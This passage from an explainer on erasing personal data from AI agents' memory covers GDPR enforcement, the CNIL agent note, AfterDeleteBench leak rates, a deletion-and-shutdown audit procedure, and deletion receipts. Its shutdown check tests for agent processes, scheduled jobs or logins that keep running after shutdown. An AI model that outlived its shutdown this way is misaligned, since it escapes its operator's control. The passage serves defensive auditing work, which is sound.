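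| Backups | Methods varied widely; some organisations just waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one | A restore brings the clinic back |
| Weak anonymisation | Several authorities found masking where organisations claimed to have anonymised data | Her name goes but the rest of the memory stays |

Some organisations also equated closing an account with erasing its data. They let people delete a profile or an app but kept the information in their internal systems. A company could make the same mistake by removing Mara's agent from her screen but keeping its memory store.

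Anonymisation can be a lawful substitute for deletion, since the GDPR doesn't apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person, but it is hard to do properly. If the company changes a memory to "User 4071 attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays", its account records still link that number to Mara, so it has only replaced her name with a code. Even if it also deletes the account record, the clinic, the weekday and other memories under the same number may still identify her. The old embedding would also remain unless the software replaced it. The authorities found that large organisations sometimes used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones did better.

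The survey is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common they are. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. Organisations with poor procedures had reason to stay silent, and the Board lists fear of an investigation as one possible explanation for not replying. Most of those that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so they were describing procedures they had rarely or never used. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

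The authorities that carried out enforcement actions thought that most refusals were justified. Some organisations rejected more than half of the erasure requests they received, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they abused the exceptions or were legally required to keep most of their records.

### Investigations and fines

Nine authorities used the review to open or continue formal investigations. The other 23 began by gathering facts, and 14 of them planned to decide on further steps afterwards. Hungary and Luxembourg were considering formal investigations, and some German authorities were considering action against organisations that hadn't answered. The Board describes the position at the end of 2025 and warns that unfinished cases may change it.

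The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The erasure fines in the report are far smaller. Finland fined a parking enforcement company €75,000 for several breaches, including keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced this to €70,000. The Netherlands fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them.

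Regulators can also order erasure without a fine, which may be more useful to someone in Mara's position. Malta's authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of a person who had asked for a quote but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it. Many complaints end before any order, when the organisation erases the data during the investigation. In Ireland, most ended in a settlement. These outcomes help the complainant but produce few decisions that explain what counts as complete erasure.

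### The French note on agents with memory

Those cases involve conventional records such as parking data and insurance quotations. In July 2026, the French regulator CNIL and CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital policy, examined how the GDPR applies to agents. Their *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user may not be able to tell whether the information is gone from all the agent's memories, and if it isn't, the agent may use it again.

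The note describes an agent's context as deleted when a task ends and its memory as persistent. But OpenClaw and the coding agents save much of their context in session transcripts, which outlast the task. A company that erased only what it called "memory" would leave these transcripts behind.

Data is harder to erase from a system of several agents, because each agent can have its own memory and some also share one. Suppose Mara's assistant passes her appointment to a second company's calendar agent, and that agent looks up the clinic through a third company's search service. According to CNIL and CIANum, a person in her position may not know which agent collected the information, where it went or which organisation to ask for its erasure. The GDPR still requires an identifiable organisation to be responsible, but their note doesn't set out which organisation that would be in a chain like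 this.

CNIL and CIANum propose several technical measures:

- Each agent would have a separate memory, without automatic access to the others.
- Memories would have a size limit, and their contents would expire or give way to newer information.
- A program would compare the agents' memories to keep them consistent and up to date.
- For each task, users could see which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order.

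Keeping memories separate would limit how far information about Mara's clinic spreads, but a program that compares memories would need access to all of them. Expiry would help people who never ask for deletion, though expired text could remain in backups or in a history table like mem0's. The record of each task would be the most useful measure for erasure, because the company could use it to find the personal data. But if the record repeated the data instead of pointing to where they are stored, the company would have to erase that copy too.

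These measures are non-binding proposals that, according to the note, still need testing. The note also suggests that the EDPB write recommendations for companies that build or use agents. The EDPB and the European Commission were already drafting guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act, and CNIL and CIANum expected those guidelines by the end of 2026. The GDPR applies to agents in the meantime, so the company can't refuse Mara's request on the grounds that regulators haven't yet explained how to search several memories at once.

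## How to audit an agent after a deletion or a shutdown

When a company confirms that it has erased everything about Mara's clinic, it may know only that its delete function ran without an error. An audit looks for the information itself. An agent that answers "cardiology" may have kept her message or may have guessed, so asking it is not enough. *AfterDeleteBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, separates memory from guessing by comparing each agent with an otherwise identical one that never received the secret information.

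### An agent and its twin

The researchers invented 200 user profiles, each with a private code, and ran two agents for each profile. One agent received a message containing the code, the memory system added the message to a summary, and the researchers then deleted the message. The other agent went through the same steps with a harmless message. A questioner who could see only the replies then asked, "What is my [name of code]?"

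The agents that had seen the code, all running Qwen2.5-7B, revealed it in 136 of 200 cases (68%). Their twins never produced it. On another 200 profiles with unfamiliar names and types of code, the rates were 64% and zero. When the memory held only separate messages and no summary, no code was recovered after the deletion, so the leak came from the summary.

Asking more questions helped only a little. Questioners could ask up to ten, and the best recovered 73.5% of the codes. Across all runs, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came from the first question. Two questioners trained by trial and error did no better than a fixed script, though all of them had to choose from the same seven questions.

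Another test split each code into a region, a word and a number, such as NORTH, KESTREL and 7193, and stored the parts in separate records. The agents also had the rule for joining the parts. Searching the files for the whole code would have found nothing, but three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of profiles. Removing everything the lineage record linked to the deleted message reduced the recovery rate to zero.

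When only the number was missing, no model produced a full code, but Mistral 7B gave the region and the word in all 104 cases on one set of profiles. An auditor who counts only full codes would record that as a perfect result.

### How the answer format hid leaks

The researchers asked the models to reply in JSON, a structured text format, so that a program could score the answers. But the layout they asked for was not the one the program could read:

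```
Requested:  {"final_prediction": {"status": "prediction", "value": "NORTH-KESTREL-7193"}}
Readable:   {"status": "prediction", "value": "NORTH-KESTREL-7193"}
```

A model could follow the instructions exactly and reveal the code but still score zero, because the request did not match the scoring program. In one test of 104 profiles, Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 cases. When the request matched the scoring program, they scored 72% and 75%.

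Qwen had scored well from the start because it often ignored the requested layout and happened to use the one the program could read. The main result of 68% may therefore be slightly too low. In a later run with the same mismatch, the program counted 137 recoveries out of 200, but 148 of the full replies contained the code. Matching the formats didn't always raise the score, and on one set of profiles it lowered Qwen's from 70% to 62%.

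An auditor should therefore save every reply in full and search all of it for the secret. The researchers didn't keep the replies from their first runs with Mistral and Phi-3, so nobody can tell whether those runs also contained leaks despite scoring zero.

### What the rates say about real products

The 68% comes from a benchmark that made its summaries by joining the messages word for word, so every code stayed in the summary. A model that writes its own summaries would drop some codes and paraphrase some facts. The three models tested were also small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT or OpenClaw would reveal a deleted fact.

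The experiment had no agent that received the code and kept it, so we can't tell how much the deletion reduced recovery, or whether a model that failed to answer had lost the code or just answered badly. An audit therefore needs a third agent that keeps the secret. If that agent can't state the secret either, a blank answer from the agent under test is weak evidence that the deletion worked.

The result also covers only stored memory. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out that removing every recorded descendant from memory doesn't repair an agent's prompt, its weights or its skills, which are saved instructions for particular tasks. It recommends testing each of these against an agent that never had the fact. If Mara's agent had turned her request into a skill called "morning portal check", clearing its memory notes would leave the skill in place.

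### The procedure

The twin design works for a whole agent if the auditor also examines the files and the agent's actions. The order of the steps matters because questioning an agent can put the secret back. When Qwen was allowed to save the codes it had just revealed, it stated them again in all 76 later sessions, compared with 64 of 76 when it saved nothing. The other two models showed no consistent effect. Even if the agent saves nothing to memory, its transcript will contain the auditor's questions and its own answers.

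1. List every store and process. Comparing disk images before and after an action, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw, finds files that the documentation leaves out. Add the outside services that receive the agent's data.
2. Make three copies of the agent, one to receive the secret and delete it, one never to receive it and one to keep it. Remove the logins to real accounts first, or several agents may start visiting the clinic's portal.
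3. Plant canaries of two kinds. A random code is easy to search for, but a summariser may drop it. An ordinary fact about an invented place is more likely to survive, perhaps in other words.
4. Let the agent work until it has written summaries, updated its index and been through a backup. Then check that the canaries reached each store, so that a later search has something to find.
5. Delete through the route a user would take, whether that is a button or a sentence in the chat. Record the time and exactly what the product replied.
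6. Search the raw files, indexes and backups before asking any questions. Look for the separate parts of each canary and read the surviving notes for paraphrases. For embeddings, record the canary's vector before the deletion and search the index file for the same bytes afterwards.
7. Question the deleted agent and both comparison agents in fresh sessions, starting with a direct question. Question any session that was open during the deletion separately, because it may still hold the fact in its context.
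8. Give the agents choices that the fact could influence, as in the revoked-preference test, and compare what they do.
9. Repeat the searches and questions after the product's stated clean-up period, after a change of embedding model and after restoring a backup.

Timing can change the result of the sixth step. Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, described a bug in which its delete command reported success up to an hour before the clean-up ran. In that time, a request for the record returned "not found", but attempts to create a new record in its place failed, which suggested that the old one still existed. An auditor can look for the same contradiction.

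The ninth step is necessary because a leftover item can be harmless at first and matter later. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) demonstrates this for a memory that computes its answers from only some of its stored entries. An entry that has no effect today can become active after somebody adds another. If such an entry stays in storage, a behaviour test on the day of the deletion can't rule out a later effect.

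Repeated restores also depend on the list of past deletions. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a design for systems that learn through stored memory, proves that a system with fixed storage cannot remember an unlimited number of deletions. With *B* bits it has at most 2^*B* states, so it can't distinguish more than that many histories. The auditor should ask how long entries stay on the list and whether any backup is kept longer.

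### The shutdown check

For a shutdown, the auditor looks for activity as well as text. Before stopping the agent, the auditor gives it a harmless long-running command, a scheduled job and a login to a test page that records every visit. The auditor then stops the agent in the usual way. Afterward, the auditor checks the process table for surviving child processes, the scheduler and service manager for pending work, and the test page's log for visits made after the shutdown. Such a visit could come from a helper agent or a cloud task that the auditor forgot to list.

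The auditor has to wait until after the job's next scheduled time and restart the machine, because some programs start only on a schedule or at startup. Finally, the auditor tries the old login, and any refresh token the agent held, from another computer.

### An audit of Mara's agent

Suppose that before Mara trusts her agent with anything else about her health, she wants to know whether it can forget. On a copy of her server, she types: "I swim at the Orvane baths on Thursdays. Check their timetable every morning at seven. The login code is KESTREL-7193." The baths don't exist, and the timetable is a page she set up herself. She lets the copy run for two days, then asks the agent to forget the baths and stop the checks. She searches the files, questions the agent, and then shuts it down.

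| Place | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging app | Search for "Orvane" on each of her devices | No message or reply mentions it |
| Transcripts | Search `agents/main/sessions/`, including files renamed ".deleted" | No match |
| Notes and summaries | Search `workspace/`, then read what is left | No match, and no paraphrase such as "busy on Thursdays" |
| Vector database | Query `memory/main.sqlite`, then search the raw file for the words and the recorded vector | Nothing in the query or the file |
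| Session open during the deletion | Ask it to arrange several appointments | It uses Thursdays about as often as the twin does |
| Fresh session | Ask where she swims and what the code is | No part of either canary appears anywhere in the reply |
| Logs | Search `/tmp/openclaw/` and `cron/runs/` | No match |
| Scheduled job | Read `cron/jobs.json` and the server's own scheduler, then wait until after seven the next morning | No job, and no visit in the test page's log |
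| Background processes | Read the process table after the shutdown and again after a restart | No process that the agent started |
| Login | Try the code from another computer after cancelling it | The test page refuses it |
| Old settings files | Search the `openclaw.json.bak` files | No match |
| Nightly backup | Restore it on an isolated machine, apply the deletion list, search the files and start the agent | Nothing returns to the live store, and she knows when the backup expires |
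| Model host's cache and logs | None available to her | She can't pass this one; she records the host's time limits and marks it untested |

OpenClaw would fail the transcript test if she only deleted the conversation, because it renames the file and keeps the contents. She could fix that by erasing the file herself. If the vector database failed its test, it might have to be rebuilt, and even then she couldn't check the hosting company's physical disks.

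She shouldn't combine the rows into a score. Eleven passes and one working login would still leave a program with access to her account.

After the audit, Mara has to wipe the test copies. They contain all the information the real agent had, including what it had about the clinic, so leaving them on a spare server would let that information survive the deletion.

### How many canaries are enough

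If an agent reveals none of 60 canaries, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose each deleted secret has a probability *p* of coming back and the canaries are independent. The chance of seeing no recoveries in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an audit recovers none of 60 canaries, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the recovery rate is 4.9%. The quick approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of canaries, gives 5%. *AfterDeleteBench* uses a more cautious two-sided interval, which raises the limit for 0 out of 50 from 5.8% to 7.1%.

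These limits assume that the test finds every secret that survives. In the benchmark, Qwen sometimes failed to state a code even when its memory contained the full code. On one set of profiles, the test counted a recovery in only 54% of the cases where the full code was in memory. If Mara's questions are no better at finding surviving secrets, the limit on how many survive is nearly twice as high.

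| Canaries, none recovered | Highest survival rate if the test catches every surviving secret | Highest rate if it catches 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The figure in the last column comes from the agent that keeps the secret. Searching the files directly also helps, because it doesn't depend on whether the model produces the right answer, but it misses paraphrases and compressed or encrypted text.

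Independence is the harder condition to meet. If Mara puts ten canaries in each of six conversations and the software summarises each conversation once, one faulty summary could keep all ten. In the worst case she has six independent tests instead of 60, and the limit is 39%. She would do better to spread the canaries over many conversations and days.

Running the same test many times doesn't help either. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 11 reliability tests on their memory software 200 times each, and 2,199 of the 2,200 runs passed. They warn that the runs were not independent, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the software would fail in use.

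Even one recovered secret proves that the deletion failed at least once, provided the twin didn't produce the same secret. The auditor can trace the surviving copy whatever the overall recovery rate.

Behaviour tests need a separate sample-size calculation because the twin's rate is rarely zero. In the revoked-preference test it was 32%. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a rise to 80% takes about 15 choices per agent, and detecting a rise to 42% takes about 360. A small test could therefore rule out a strong influence on Mara's appointments but not a slight one.

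### What OWASP and RAND require

Two public guides cover parts of this audit. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security standards, has 191 testable requirements at three levels and recommends at least the second level for most systems in use. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, offers advice tailored to a system's risks and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

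OWASP's more detailed statements on deletion come from a draft. OWASP's *付録 D*, a March 2026 copy on a Japanese translation site, lists the controls in English. RAND's advice is spread over several pages, including *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*.

| Question | OWASP's March 2026 draft | RAND's guide |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go? | Data in datasets, model checkpoints, embeddings, logs and backups | Stored memory that is no longer needed |
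| How? | Deletion that spreads to each of these places | Disable, encrypt or purge it |
| What evidence? | A deletion log that nobody can alter, and tests of unlearned models | None named for a purge |
| What happens at shutdown? | It extends to tools, search systems, credentials and memory stores | Decommissioning belongs to the design and operation stages |
| What about logins? | Agents have their own credentials, which the operator can revoke quickly | Each application has its own token and only the access it needs |

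OWASP's draft is closer to what Mara needs. It warns against deleting records from a database but not from the embeddings, and against a shutdown that leaves connections to tools open. It also allows less than 24 hours to process a withdrawal of consent, whereas the GDPR sets no number of hours for erasure. But a requirement to extend deletions to embeddings doesn't establish that the vectors have been removed from the file, so the auditor still has to check the file.

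RAND's memory control is meant to make stored memory inaccessible to the AI system's searches. A soft deletion could do that while still leaving the text on the disk. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for running systems omit this control, though their internal-use list includes encrypting data in transit. A company that adopted only the baseline could encrypt Mara's message on its way to the agent and then keep it indefinitely.

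An auditor who cites OWASP should use the current version and give the version number. The draft's privacy chapter contained the deletion requirements, but none of the 12 chapters in version 1.0 is devoted to privacy. Chapter 8 of version 1.0 covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. Some requirement numbers also refer to different requirements now. Requirement 9.4.3 concerned tamper-evident logs in the draft and now concerns changing agents' credentials on a schedule.

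### What a deletion receipt proves

Some memory systems issue a receipt when they delete something. The one in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* is unusually well specified. When a user asks for a fact to be erased, the software takes these steps:

1. It records that three stores have to delete the fact: a word index, a table of dates and the information that accompanies the embeddings.
2. It adds a deletion marker for the fact.
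3. Each store deletes its entries and reports back.
4. The software queries all three again to confirm that the entries are gone.
5. It writes the results into a receipt and seals it with a code computed from the contents and a secret key.

If any store still has entries, the receipt records that the erasure was incomplete. The receipt is better evidence than a message saying "deleted" because, in the fourth step, the software checks the stores again instead of repeating the results they returned. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude backups and other machines from the receipt. The check would also miss text in the database's free pages, because a query reads only live rows.

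*MMLA* proves that the check will detect any change someone makes to a sealed record without the key, unless they break the cryptography. The proof doesn't cover a stolen key, an error in the code that wrote the receipt, or the reuse of a genuine old receipt. Mara could guard against reuse by sending a random number with her request and asking for the receipt to include it.

The operator holds the key and can therefore seal a false receipt. An outside auditor needs the key to check this kind of seal, and anyone with the key can forge one. A public-key signature would let outsiders check a receipt without being able to write one, but a dishonest operator could still sign a false statement.

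Honest operators can also be wrong. In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues withdrew their claim that their software took trust into account when it forgot facts. The software called this feature for every fact, but the feature looked for a column in the wrong table, didn't find it, and changed nothing, without raising an error. They conclude that a mechanism's failure can't be detected from a signal the mechanism itself produces, which is a good reason to test a deletion with something other than its receipt.

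Most operators can't prove that they deleted an agent's data. tianpan.co (2026) reported in April that no major commercial vector database had a way to prove deletion, and that they offered only a delete function and audit logs.

### What an outside auditor cannot see

An outsider with two ordinary accounts can still run part of the audit. The auditor gives one account a canary (a unique, made-up fact), deletes the canary, and then asks both accounts the same questions on the same day, so that a model update doesn't affect only one of them. A test page that logs visits can also reveal scheduled tasks that kept running after they should have stopped. Any leak found this way is evidence against the product.

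Finding no deleted data is much weaker evidence than finding some. The auditor can't search the company's files, backups, caches or employees' copies, and can't tell whether the agent has lost a fact or a filter is blocking it. An auditor who checked only what appeared on screen would have passed Amazon while it was still keeping deleted Alexa transcripts.

The auditor needs the company's help to test anything beyond what the screen shows. The company could let the auditor plant canaries in a test system with the same software, search that system's storage and watch staff restore a backup. These tests would show whether the design works. The auditor would still have to rely on the company's logs, and the people who keep them, to learn whether the company ran the same procedure on Mara's own records.
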